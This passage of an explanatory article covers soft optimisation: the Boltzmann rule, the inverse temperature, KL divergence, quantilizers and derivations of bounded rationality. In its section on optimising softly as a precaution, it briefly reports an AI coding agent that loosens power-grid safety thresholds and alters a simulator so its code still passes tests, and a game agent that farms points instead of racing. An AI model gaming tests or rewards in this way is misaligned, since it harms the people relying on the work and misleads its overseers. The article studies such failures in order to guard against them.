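# Soft optimisation: the inverse temperature as a measure of bounded rationality, and its relation to quantilizers

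## What is soft optimisation, and what does the inverse temperature do?

Soft optimisation is any way of choosing among options that favours the higher-scoring ones but limits the score's influence on the choice. It lies between an agent that always takes the top-scoring option, as textbook decision theory prescribes, and one that ignores the score and acts out of habit or at random. Economists and psychologists use soft rules to describe people who usually, but not always, pick the better option. Engineers use them in training language models, and AI safety researchers study them as a protection against objectives that leave something out. In the most common soft rule, the Boltzmann rule, a number called the inverse temperature sets where the agent sits between the two extremes.

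### Why the top score can be the wrong choice

Suppose an agent must pick one action from a list, using only a score U(a) for each action a. Its designer cares about a different quantity, V(a), which nobody has written down in full. U is the proxy utility and V the true utility. The difference c(a) = U(a) − V(a) is the cost of the action, the amount by which the proxy overstates the action's true utility.

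A university that wants good research but promotes people by the number of papers they publish is using a proxy of this kind. In this example, from the EA Forum entry on Goodhart's law, a researcher who wants the promotion can split one paper into three incomplete ones, which raises U by two but does not raise V. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, as given by von Gaudecker and Stenhammar in *Proxy failure*.

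This can happen without anyone gaming the measure. Suppose a hundred actions are each worth 5, and the proxy independently scores each one 4 or 6 with equal probability. The proxy is right on average, but the top-scoring action will almost certainly have a score of 6 and still be worth only 5. Picking the highest score partly selects for overestimates. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* derives the general result that even a proxy that is an unbiased estimate of true utility tends to overestimate the utility of the action that maximises the proxy.

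A one-point error is harmless. The bad cases come from actions that the designer never considered when writing the score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It collected the most points by travelling in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and it never finished the race. Points are a fair guide to good racing among the things that ordinary players do, but not among the extremely high-scoring actions that a maximiser picks.

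### The base distribution and the Boltzmann rule

When actions have the same score, a soft optimiser chooses among them according to its base distribution, γ, which gives each action's probability before any optimisation. The base distribution can be uniform, if nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, or it can describe what a human would probably do in the same situation. For a language model, it is usually the model's output distribution before the training in question, known in the language-model literature as the reference policy or reference model.

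The Boltzmann rule reweights γ by the score. The agent chooses action a with probability

p(a) = γ(a)·exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ γ(b)·exp(βU(b)), summed over all actions b.

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. The work happens in the factor exp(βU(a)), and the easiest way to see what it does is to compare two actions:

p(a) / p(b) = [γ(a) / γ(b)] · exp(β[U(a) − U(b)]).

The odds of choosing one action over another are their odds under the base distribution, multiplied by e^β for each unit of utility the first has over the second. Utility affects these odds only through differences, so adding the same constant to every action's utility leaves them unchanged.

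The name "inverse temperature" comes from physics. In a body at a fixed temperature, states of high energy are exponentially less likely than states of low energy, and the difference is greater when the body is colder. Soft optimisation uses the same formula, with utility in place of negative energy and β equal to one over the temperature. A higher β therefore corresponds to a lower temperature and makes choices more decisive and less erratic. As Dymetman (2026) points out in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, several fields arrived at the rule independently, and it is known as Boltzmann, Gibbs or softmax, or as logit choice in economics.

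At β = 0 every factor exp(βU(a)) equals 1, and the agent draws from γ. As β grows without limit, the best-scoring action outweighs all others and the agent becomes a maximiser. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) note in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that this limit is the best action in the support of the base distribution, meaning the actions to which γ gives some probability. An action with γ(a) = 0 keeps probability zero at any β. If several actions tie for the best score, they share the probability in proportion to their weights in γ. A negative β favours low scores, and Wang et al. leave open its use for proxies so bad that their opposite is a better guide.

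### Three actions

Suppose three actions have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and the base distribution is uniform, so each starts with a probability of one third. At β = 1 the factors are 1, e ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%. The agent prefers the best action but still chooses another about one time in three. At β = 5 it chooses the best action 99.3% of the time, so it is practically a maximiser.

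| β | P(U = 0) | P(U = 1) | P(U = 2) | Density ratio of the best action | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 18.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 2.00 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 2.60 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 2.98 | 1.06 |
| ∞ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 1.10 |

The last two columns measure how far the agent has moved from its base distribution. The density ratio p(a)/γ(a) is how many times as likely the agent is to take action a as the base distribution is. At β = 1, the agent takes the best action about twice as often as a random draw from the base distribution would, and the worst action about a quarter as often. The ratio cannot exceed 3 when the base distribution has three equally likely actions, but it could rise to a million if the best action had a base probability of one in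 a million.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) turns these ratios into one number for the whole distribution. It is the average of their logarithms, taken over the agent's own choices:

KL(p‖γ) = Σ p(a)·log[p(a)/γ(a)].

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the agent's distribution and the base distribution are the same. The table uses natural logarithms, so the KL divergence there cannot exceed log 3 ≈ 1.10. Because the KL divergence is an average, it can stay small while one density ratio is large. For example, if an action has probability one in a million under the base distribution and one in a thousand under the agent's, its density ratio is 1,000, but it adds only 0.001 × log 1,000, or about 0.007, to the KL divergence. If that action is disastrous, a limit on the average is a weaker safeguard than a limit on the largest ratio.

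No rule gets a higher expected score than the Boltzmann rule at the same KL divergence from the base. This is why *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) can describe the inverse temperature as an exchange rate between units of utility and units of information.

### β means nothing without the scale of the utility

The value of β depends on the units of utility. In the Boltzmann rule β and U occur only as a product, so doubling all the utilities has the same effect as doubling β, since exp(β·2U) = exp(2β·U). If the three actions have utilities 0, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2, and β stays at 1, the probabilities become 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%, the same as in the row for β = 2. Similarly, an agent with β = 1 and utility in dollars behaves identically to an agent with β = 0.01 and utility in cents.

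Ortega and colleagues turn this into a definition of equivalent decision problems. Multiplying the inverse temperature by some factor, and dividing every utility's distance from the certainty-equivalent by the same factor, changes neither the choice probabilities nor the value of the whole problem to the agent. The certainty-equivalent is the sure utility that the agent would accept in place of the choice. So "β = 5" alone does not describe how rational or cautious an agent is. Two values of β are comparable only if they apply to the same utility function in the same units. The product of β and the spread between good and bad actions is more informative. In the three-action example the spread is 2, so at β = 1 the odds of choosing the best action over the worst are 7.4 to 1.

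### The same letter for opposite things

Many papers on language-model training use β for the temperature rather than the inverse temperature. The usual training objective is the expected reward minus a coefficient times the KL divergence from the reference model. The solution is the Boltzmann rule with that coefficient, the temperature, in the denominator of the exponent. Dymetman and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) both write the coefficient as β, so the exponential factor is exp(r/β), where r is the reward. In this notation, β = 0.1 corresponds to an inverse temperature of 10, and raising β makes the model more conservative.

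Other letters are just as ambiguous. *GIFT* (2026) uses λ for the coefficient on the KL divergence, which makes the inverse temperature 1/λ. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) multiply the reward by λ, which they interpret as optimisation pressure, so their λ is the inverse temperature, as it is for most game theorists. Ortega and colleagues use α, and *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses η. The reliable test is what the symbol multiplies. An inverse temperature multiplies the score, while a temperature multiplies the penalty for leaving the base distribution.

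A chatbot's "temperature" setting is also different from β, because it sharpens or flattens the model's own output probabilities and involves no reward. Wang and colleagues use both adjustments at once, with a separate parameter for each. They raise the base distribution to a power α and multiply the reward by β, which has the same meaning in their paper as it does here.

### An agent that cannot search further, and an agent that should not

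People use soft choice for two different reasons. One is that the agent cannot do any better. Ortega and colleagues give the example of looking for the longest straw. You can measure every straw in a handful but not in a huge unsorted pile, where nothing obviously beats pulling out straws at random until one is long enough. An agent in that position ends up with a good option rather than the best one, and from outside its choices look random with a tilt towards high utility. Ortega and colleagues assume that a single parameter, the inverse temperature β, can summarise whatever limits the agent, be it time, memory or computing power. On this view, the utility function is assumed to be correct, every increase in β is an improvement, and the base distribution represents what the agent knows about good options before it starts to look.

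The other reason to optimise softly is that the designer does not trust the score. *New paper*, a 2015 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and whose utility function contains nothing about market crashes. The designer worries because such a system may be perfectly able to find the top-scoring plan. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs the software of a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An agent that acted at random would hardly get a code change accepted, let alone black out a region. In their account the danger comes from competence, and one remedy is to limit optimisation on purpose. The blog post *Soft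 optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting the amount of optimisation by how much the system knows about the utility function, so that it optimises less hard in unfamiliar situations.

Softness is then a precaution. The designer chooses β, a higher value can make things worse, and the base distribution represents behaviour that people already trust. In the boat race, suppose that human players circle for points in one race out of 10,000, and that circling scores two units more than finishing. With the human players as the base distribution, an agent circles in about 0.07% of races at β = 1 and in 69% at β = 5. Circling stays rare only while β times the gain in score is well below the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is about 9.2.

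Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer, the best-known rule designed purely as a precaution. It ranks the actions by proxy utility and draws at random from the top fraction q (such as the top 10%) according to the base distribution. At q = 1 it reproduces the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser, as Carey notes. For values in between, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

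The same formula can describe an agent that optimises softly because its search is limited and one made to do so as a precaution against a bad objective. But evidence that people choose softly because they cannot examine every option does not show that softness protects against a bad objective. Faster hardware lets a limited agent search more, which raises its β and removes any protection its slowness happened to give. A designer who wants softness as a precaution therefore has to impose it on an agent that is able to optimise harder.

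## Why would a limited agent choose by the Boltzmann rule?

The Boltzmann rule is one of many soft rules. An agent could instead take the best action nine times in ten and otherwise choose at random, or stop at the first action that clears some threshold. But economists, psychologists and computer scientists have repeatedly derived the Boltzmann rule from different assumptions about what limits the agent. The agent may have limited resources for thinking, misjudge its options, or make mistakes when carrying out its choice. β measures something different in each case, and an objection to one derivation may not apply to another.

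### Paying to think

Ortega and colleagues assume that a limited agent does not know its own limits. It tries to maximise the utility U of the outcome and runs out of resources at a moment it cannot foresee. To an outside observer, it looks as if the agent had deliberately weighed utility against the cost C of deliberation. The assumption avoids an infinite regress. If the agent instead set out to maximise U − C, its task would be no easier, because this is itself a problem of perfect optimisation with its own cost of solving. Subtracting that cost would create a third problem, and so on without end.

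In their theory this cost is the KL divergence from the base distribution, divided by β. The observer can describe the agent as maximising

F[p] = Σ p(a)·U(a) − (1/β)·KL(p‖γ),

a quantity they call the free energy, after its counterpart in physics. The Boltzmann rule follows in a few lines. Write p_β for the Boltzmann distribution, so that p_β(a) = γ(a)·exp(βU(a))/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the utility gives

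U(a) = (1/β)·log[p_β(a)/γ(a)] + (1/β)·log Z.

Put this into F, and the terms in γ cancel:

F[p] = (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(p‖p_β).

The subtracted term is zero when p = p_β and positive otherwise, so the Boltzmann distribution p_β maximises F. Any other rule falls short of that maximum by its KL divergence from p_β, divided by β.

The maximum, (1/β)·log Z, is the certainty equivalent of the whole decision. It approaches the utility of the best action as β goes to infinity, the average utility under γ as β goes to zero, and the utility of the worst action as β goes to minus infinity. The last case suits a choice made by an opponent. For the three equally likely actions with utilities 0, 1 and 2, the value at β = 1 is 1.31, which is the expected utility of 1.58 minus 0.27 for information. At β = 5 the value is 1.78.

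β can represent either a fixed exchange rate, with each unit of information worth 1/β units of utility, or a fixed limit on information. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) compares a writer who improves an article until the deadline with a student who does the least work that will earn a pass. The writer maximises utility with limited resources, while the student minimises the resources used to reach a required utility. Both problems lead to the same family of Boltzmann distributions, with β set by the constraint. The exchange rate and the limit have different effects when the stakes change. If all utilities double, an agent with a fixed exchange rate processes more information and chooses more decisively. An agent with a fixed limit keeps the same choice probabilities, so the β that describes it halves.

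### Deliberation as search

The derivation so far assumes that the cost is a KL divergence. Ortega and colleagues justify this by treating deliberation as a search in which the agent draws at random from a large set until it hits a smaller target set. They require the cost to depend continuously on the target's share of the large set, to be higher for smaller shares, and to be the same whether the agent narrows the set in one stage or two. Shares multiply from stage to stage (a tenth of a tenth is a hundredth) but costs must add, and only a logarithm turns products into sums, so the cost must be −(1/β)·log(share). Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, notes that these requirements are essentially the axioms from which Claude Shannon derived entropy, information theory's standard measure of uncertainty.

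Suppose a bag holds 1,000 tickets for each of the three actions, and the agent deliberates by throwing tickets away. It keeps all 1,000 tickets for the best action, 368 for the middle one and 135 for the worst. A random draw from the remaining 1,503 reproduces the Boltzmann probabilities at β = 1, about 67%, 24% and 9%. If we measure deliberation by the negative log of the fraction of tickets kept, the total is −log(0.501), or 0.69. The same measure applied to each action's tickets separately gives 0 for the best action, 1 for the middle one and 2 for the worst, which averages 0.42 over the agent's choices. The difference of 0.27 is the KL divergence, which Ortega and colleagues interpret as a penalty for not knowing in advance which action will be drawn.

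In this example, the separate costs of 0, 1 and 2 are each a constant minus the corresponding utility. Ortega and colleagues define utility by this relation, which is the most contestable step in their argument. Anyone who thinks of utility as money or welfare has no obvious reason to believe that good actions are the ones that take little deliberation to settle on. Gottwald and Braun avoid the step by treating utility and probability as independent quantities that only optimisation connects, but they then need another reason to prefer the KL divergence to other costs.

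### Misjudging the options

The random-utility model, which economists associate above all with Daniel McFadden, assumes that thinking uses no resources. The agent misjudges the utility of each action by a random amount and takes the action that looks best, the one with the highest U(a) + ε(a)/β. If the ε(a) are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a uniform base distribution. A non-uniform base distribution γ adds a fixed term, (log γ(a))/β, to the utility of each action. The errors ε(a)/β have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so β measures how accurately the agent evaluates its options.

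Suppose each action has an alarm that can go off at any moment, at a constant rate of exp(βU(a)) per minute. The chance that a given alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann rule. Minus the logarithm of an alarm's waiting time equals βU(a) plus Gumbel noise, so the first alarm to go off belongs to the action with the highest noisy utility.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, remark that there is no clear reason in economics or psychology why errors of judgement should follow a Gumbel distribution. Normally distributed errors would give a different rule, known as probit. One possible reason is that Gumbel noise tends to appear when an agent takes the maximum of many independent noisy quantities. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, suggests that an agent that plans ahead by repeatedly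 maximising over noisy estimates might accumulate roughly Gumbel errors, but leaves the exact argument open. Pitis also cites John Yellott's 1977 result that, with three or more options and independent, identically distributed errors added to the utilities, Gumbel noise is the only kind for which the odds between two actions do not depend on the other options.

### Keeping the odds the same on every menu

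The psychologist Duncan Luce made this property an axiom in 1959, and economists know it as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Many sensible rules violate it. Pitis gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a guess for the value of each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest guess. Suppose action a is worth 2 or 5 and action b is worth 0 or 4, each with equal probability. If only these two are available, the agent chooses a in three cases out of four, so the odds of a against b are 3 to 1. If we add an action c that is certainly worth 3, the agent chooses a in two cases, b in one and c in one, so the odds of a against b drop to 2 to 1.

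Pitis strengthens Luce's axiom by assuming that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference d in their utilities, through some function ψ(d), and adds that a better action is always more probable. The odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. With three actions, therefore,

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂).

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β. A base distribution γ multiplies the odds by the fixed factor γ(a)/γ(b). The argument fails with only two actions. In that case, any increasing function of the difference works, provided that swapping the actions inverts the odds. The axioms do not determine β, which could reflect haste, noise or a designer's decision. Luce wanted to describe how people choose, while Pitis uses the axioms to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose.

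Pitis also derives a value for the decision that differs from the one in the free-energy account. In standard expected-utility theory, a random choice is worth the average of its outcomes. Pitis applies this averaging only to chance events that the environment imposes. When the agent itself makes the choice, it could still do otherwise, and Pitis assigns value to that freedom. Under a further axiom, the probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value the menu of available actions would lose without it. It follows that the menu is worth (1/β)·log Σ exp(βU(a)), which is the expected utility plus a bonus for the spread of the agent's choices (their entropy divided by β).

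For the three actions at β = 1, this value is 2.41, which is more than the best action alone is worth. It exceeds the free energy, 1.31, by log 3 ≈ 1.10, the logarithm of the number of actions. The two accounts predict the same choices from this menu but different choices between menus. Pitis's agent prefers a menu of ten equally good actions to a menu with only one of them, while an agent that maximises free energy with a uniform base distribution is indifferent. Pitis concedes that the axiom about value is a strong assumption, and that the framework assumes the value of choosing without explaining it.

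### Deciding what to find out

Matějka and McKay study an agent that does not know the payoffs of its actions but can investigate them at a cost. Their example is a firm that decides how long to interview job candidates and what to ask them. The agent can ask any question, and the cost is λ times the expected reduction in its uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy. They prove that under the best strategy, the agent chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule applied to their true payoffs, with β = 1/λ and an extra weight for each action that depends on the agent's prior beliefs. If the agent cannot tell the actions apart in advance, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann rule with a uniform base.

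These weights amount to the best base distribution the agent could choose. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, Gottwald and Braun (2018) show this by maximising the free energy over both γ and p, across all the situations the agent may meet. The best γ is the agent's own average behaviour over those situations. With this γ, the average KL divergence becomes the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how closely the action tracks the situation, so the information cost is the same as in Matějka and McKay's model.

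Suppose a commuter's usual route is the faster one on nine mornings in ten, and taking the slower route loses one unit of utility. If β is below log 9 ≈ 2.2, finding out about the traffic is not worth the attention it takes, and the commuter always takes the usual route. At β = 3 the commuter switches on 55% of the mornings when the other route is faster, and on 0.3% of the rest. An agent whose base distribution was fixed at 90% and 10% would switch on 23% of the mornings when the other route is faster, even at β = 1. With costly attention the base distribution changes with β and can exclude an action, whereas a designer who uses softness as a precaution needs a fixed base.

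### An unsteady hand

An agent may know which action is best and still fail to carry it out. *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000; published in revised form in 2002) models a decision-maker who must make an effort to avoid mistakes when implementing a desired outcome. Mattsson and Weibull subtract the disutility of this effort from the utility of the outcome, and use axioms to characterise a disutility function that yields the Boltzmann rule. As Gottwald and Braun describe the argument, this disutility is again the KL divergence. The axioms behind it are that the disutility of narrowing down a set of equally likely outcomes increases the further one narrows it, and that the total disutility does not depend on how one divides the decision into steps.

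For an archer, γ would be where the arrows land without aiming, and β would be higher the less effort it takes to hold the bow steady. Mattsson and Weibull also note that their approach, unlike the usual random-utility model, adjusts the achieved utility for the number of alternatives. Like the free energy, it gives no bonus merely for having more alternatives.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to the rule goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The Boltzmann rule keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option gets one third. Adding the blue bus therefore reduces the predicted share of driving from one half to one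 third. A sensible prediction would leave the car at one half and split the other half between the buses.

Pitis applies the problem to a language model that chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. With a uniform base distribution, the paraphrases together get 91% of the probability, leaving 9% for the one distinct response. The same assumption can distort training. Pitis reports a 2023 finding by Xu and colleagues that reward models, which learn to score responses from human comparisons, systematically misrank responses when one kind has many near-duplicates among the candidates.

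McFadden's remedy, the nested logit model, groups similar options and uses one inverse temperature, μ, between the groups and another, β, within them. If the traveller first chooses between car and bus and then between the buses, the buses' combined share is 67% when μ equals β, 59% when μ is half of β and 52% when it is a tenth. In terms of noise, a traveller who misjudges the red bus probably misjudges the blue one in the same direction, so the errors for the two buses are not independent. The formula does not determine which options belong together, so someone has to decide.

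A non-uniform base distribution also solves the problem. If γ gives the car one half and each bus a quarter, and all three have the same utility, the shares stay at 50%, 25% and 25% at any β. Ortega and colleagues show more generally that dividing an option into finer ones leaves Z unchanged, as long as the parts share its base probability and their certainty-equivalent equals its utility. Debreu's example causes trouble because it spreads γ evenly over labels. In the costly-attention model the agent makes this correction itself. Matějka and McKay prove that it ignores a duplicate if it knows in advance that the two actions have the same payoff, even if it does not know the payoff. The objection is therefore serious for Luce's axiom on a raw list of options and for independent noise, but it applies to the free energy only when γ is chosen carelessly.

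### Would another cost do as well?

Gottwald and Braun test the choice of the KL divergence by starting from a weaker assumption about how to measure the resources a decision uses. They borrow the idea of a transfer from welfare economics, where moving income from a richer person to a poorer one makes incomes more equal. Deliberation does the reverse with probability, shifting it from a less likely option to a more likely one. (If the base distribution γ is not uniform, "likely" means likely relative to γ.) They accept any function that rises with every such shift as a measure of the resources used. The KL divergence qualifies, but so do squared distance and many other measures, and each has its own soft rule with its own β.

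These rules can look quite different. If the cost for the three actions is the sum of the squared differences between p and γ, the agent stops taking the worst action at β = 2/3 and always takes the best from β = 2 onwards, whereas a Boltzmann agent excludes no action at finite β. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows more generally that, for any random-utility model with additive noise and a given prior belief, some cost of information produces the same choice probabilities. Limited attention therefore implies the Boltzmann rule only when combined with Shannon's measure of the cost.

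The KL divergence is additive, meaning that it assigns a decision the same total whether the agent makes it in one step or several. Gottwald and Braun prove that it is the only one of these cost functions, up to a constant factor, with this property. Under the f-divergences, a large family of alternatives, the total for one big decision is at least as high as for the smaller decisions that make it up, so an agent could lower the total by splitting the decision. Gottwald and Braun suggest that the KL divergence may be the minimum for any procedure, but they have not proved this for cost functions in general.

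Ortega and colleagues also assume additivity when they let the agent narrow its options in stages, and Mattsson and Weibull assume it about effort. Matějka and McKay's entropy cost is additive by construction. These three derivations share a premise, so their agreement is less impressive than agreement from unrelated premises would be. Yellott's result likewise ties Gumbel noise to Luce's axiom. Most of the arguments for the Boltzmann form rest on one of two ideas, either that costs add up or that the odds between two options don't depend on the rest of the menu. Pitis still takes the convergence of so many arguments as evidence that the form is structurally important.

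### One number for time, memory and attention

In their 2018 paper, Gottwald and Braun defend a view close to Ortega and colleagues' assumption that one β can sum up all of an agent's limits. They use the KL divergence as a stand-in for any resource, arguing that processing more information must always take more of that resource. Their 2019 paper proves that every cost function they admit rises with β along the Boltzmann curve, including those unrelated to the KL divergence, so a higher β takes more of whichever resource one counts.

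In some cases β can be a count. Gottwald and Braun point out that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, is a Boltzmann rule. The actions are hypotheses, the base distribution is the prior, the utility of a hypothesis is the average log-probability it gives to the observations, and β is the number of observations.

All this ranks agents but doesn't determine how much time or memory a given β requires. Finding one name in a list of 1,000 always takes about ten bits of information, but the number of comparisons depends on the method. If the list is alphabetical, one can halve the remaining names at each step and finish in about ten comparisons, while an unsorted list can take a thousand. Ortega and colleagues' own model measures the resources a search uses by the logarithm of the expected number of draws. By that measure, a search that takes a thousand draws uses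 only three times the resources of one that takes ten, though it takes a hundred times as long if every draw takes the same time.

The assumption also fails when different parts of a decision have different limits. In Gottwald and Braun's framework, an agent that first picks a category and then an item within it may need a separate β for each step. Someone who has little time to choose a restaurant but a whole evening to study the menu has a low β for the first decision and a high one for the second. No single β reproduces both steps, because the extra time with the menu cannot make up for a hurried choice of restaurant. The nested logit model has this same two-step structure.

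## How many alternatives does the agent effectively consider?

A value of β is easier to picture as a number of options, which can be counted in two ways. As β rises, the agent inspects more alternatives before choosing one, but fewer alternatives have a real chance of being chosen. For example, an employer filling a demanding post might read 200 applications, only a handful of which had a real chance. For an easy post, the same employer might read four applications and hire the fourth applicant, although any of a hundred would have done.

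### Drawing until an option is good enough

Since β alone doesn't determine how much work a decision takes, any count of inspected options assumes a particular search method. Ortega and colleagues use rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution when one can only draw from another. The agent must be able to draw actions from γ and evaluate the utility of each one it draws. It must also know the highest utility on offer, Umax. It then repeats three steps:

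1. Draw an action a at random from γ.
2. Calculate exp(β(U(a) − Umax)), which lies between 0 and 1.
3. Accept a with that probability. Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.

The agent always accepts the best action if it comes up. It accepts an action that falls short of the best by 1/β about 37% of the time, and one that falls short by 5/β less than 1% of the time.

The result is the Boltzmann rule. The chance that a given round ends with the agent accepting action a is γ(a)·exp(β(U(a) − Umax)). The factor exp(−βUmax) is the same for every action, so the accepted actions occur in proportion to γ(a)·exp(βU(a)). Adding up over all actions, a round ends in acceptance with probability Z·exp(−βUmax), and therefore

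expected number of draws = exp(βUmax) / Z.

For the three actions with utilities 0, 1 and 2, the acceptance probabilities at β = 1 are the fractions of tickets kept in the earlier bag example. About half of all draws are accepted, so the agent needs two draws on average. At β = 5 it needs 2.98. These averages equal the density ratios of the best action given in the first section, because p(a)/γ(a) for that action is also exp(βUmax)/Z. An agent that takes the best action a thousand times as often as the base distribution does therefore needs an average of a thousand draws per decision with this method.

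The agent never has to calculate Z or compare two options. Ortega and colleagues point out that it can judge whether an option is good enough without knowing the others, which it would need to know to judge whether the option is the best. The agent can therefore inspect many options in parallel and take any that it accepts. Drawing in random order also protects it against an adversary who places the good options at the end of a fixed list. Prior knowledge shortens the search, and if γ puts all its weight on the best action, a single draw is enough.

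The method's weak point is that the agent has to know Umax. Ortega and colleagues prove that the method produces the right distribution if the agent's target is at or above the true maximum. However, each unit of overestimation multiplies the number of draws by e^β. If the target is too low, the agent accepts everything above it with certainty, so it behaves like a Boltzmann agent that gives no credit for utility beyond the target.

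### A million policies

Ortega and colleagues simulated this procedure on a set of one million policies. For the utilities, they squared a million evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and assigned the results to the policies in random order. They used a uniform base distribution and sampled 300 choices at each value of β. Average utility rose with β at a diminishing rate, while the number of policies inspected was roughly proportional to β. They add that the size of the set doesn't affect performance, as long as the utilities keep the same overall shape.

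Near x = 1 the curve x² has a slope of 2, so for small δ, a fraction δ/2 of the policies have a utility within δ of the maximum. At large β, the agent mostly accepts policies within about 1/β of the maximum, which are a fraction 1/(2β) of the set, so it needs about 2β draws. The exact integral gives 18.9 draws at β = 10 and 99 draws at β = 50. The number of policies does not enter the calculation, so the answer is the same for a billion policies. The calculation fails only when the set is so small that few policies are within 1/β of the maximum.

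With those 99 draws the agent gets an average utility of 0.98. A maximiser that knows nothing about the order of the policies would have to evaluate all one million to gain the remaining 0.02. The length of individual searches varies a lot, because each draw succeeds or fails independently. At β = 50, about one search in ten ends within 10 draws, and one in ten takes more than 226. An agent that wants to be 99% sure of having accepted something must allow for 454 draws.

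### Dividing the options more finely

A longer list of options does not necessarily take longer to search. Suppose that each of the three actions comes in a thousand variants of equal utility, which split the action's base probability between them. The list now has 3,000 entries, but a draw still has a one-in-three chance of being a variant of the best action. Acceptance depends only on utility, so the agent still needs two draws on average at β = 1.

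The variants may also differ in utility. As in the bus example, Z stays the same if their certainty-equivalent equals the utility of the original action, and so does the chance of acceptance for a given target. But some of the variants must then be better than the original action, and the agent may have to raise its target to match. Suppose the best action, with utility 2, turns out to consist of two equally likely variants with utilities 2.3 and 1.57. At β = 1 their certainty-equivalent is 2, so Z is unchanged. But the highest utility is now 2.3, and raising the target to match increases the expected number of draws from 2.0 to 2.7. Finer division therefore leaves the effort unchanged only if no variant has a utility above the old target.

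### How many options stay in play

The other count is the number of options that the agent might still choose. Gottwald and Braun describe the simplest form of decision-making as elimination, in which the agent starts with N options and uses resources to narrow them down, if possible to one. If the remaining options are equally likely, one can simply count them. A Boltzmann agent with finite β, however, makes the poor options improbable without eliminating any.

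The effective number extends the count to such cases. It is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty about the choice:

effective number = exp(H), where H = −Σ p(a)·log p(a) is the entropy.

Of the three actions, the agent effectively considers 3 at β = 0, 2.3 at β = 1, 1.6 at β = 2 and 1.04 at β = 5.

If the base distribution γ isn't uniform, a share is more useful than a number. The effective share is exp(−KL), where KL is the KL divergence of the agent's distribution over actions from γ. Suppose an agent only takes actions that make up 10% of γ and keeps their relative odds unchanged. Each of these actions becomes ten times as likely, so the KL divergence is log 10 and the effective share is 10%. For the same reason, a quantilizer's effective share is its fraction q. For a uniform base distribution over N options, the entropy is log N − KL, so the effective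 number is N·exp(−KL). The effective share doesn't depend on how finely one lists the options. Splitting every action into a thousand equivalent variants multiplies the effective number by a thousand but doesn't change the effective share.

In the simulation with a million policies, the effective share is 15.5% at β = 10 and 2.8% at β = 50. At β = 50, the agent inspects 99 policies on average, but the effective share corresponds to about 28,000. These are roughly the policies it would have had a good chance of accepting if it had come across them.

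The expected number of draws is at least the reciprocal of the effective share, which is 36 here, because the expected number of draws equals the largest density ratio, while the reciprocal is the geometric average of the density ratios over the agent's choices. The logarithm of the expected number of draws exceeds that of the reciprocal by β times the gap between the best utility and the agent's average utility.

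The effective number of options can also be calculated from the probability that two independent choices by the same agent coincide, which is Σ p(a)². For k equally likely options this probability is 1/k, so its reciprocal can serve as the effective number, which ecologists call the inverse Simpson index. Physicists call the sum itself the participation ratio, and *The Longest Increasing Subsequence Problem revisited* (2026) uses it to measure the effective number of dominant configurations. The inverse Simpson index gives more weight to the most likely options than exp(H) does, and never exceeds it. For the three actions at β = 1, the index is 1.96 and exp(H) is 2.30.

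### A million options with normally distributed utilities

In the simulation, utilities had a ceiling and many policies came close to it. Many real scores follow a bell curve instead, with a few exceptional options far above the rest. So suppose that each of a million options has a utility drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is a well-known model in physics. Derrida proposed it in *The Random Energy Model* (1980) as an exactly solvable model of a disordered system, in which every configuration has an independent random energy. For example, twenty magnets that can each point up or down have 2²⁰ configurations, or just over a million.

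The number of options with utility near u is proportional to exp(−u²/2), and the Boltzmann rule multiplies it by exp(βu). The product can be rearranged:

exp(βu − u²/2) = exp(β²/2) · exp(−(u − β)²/2).

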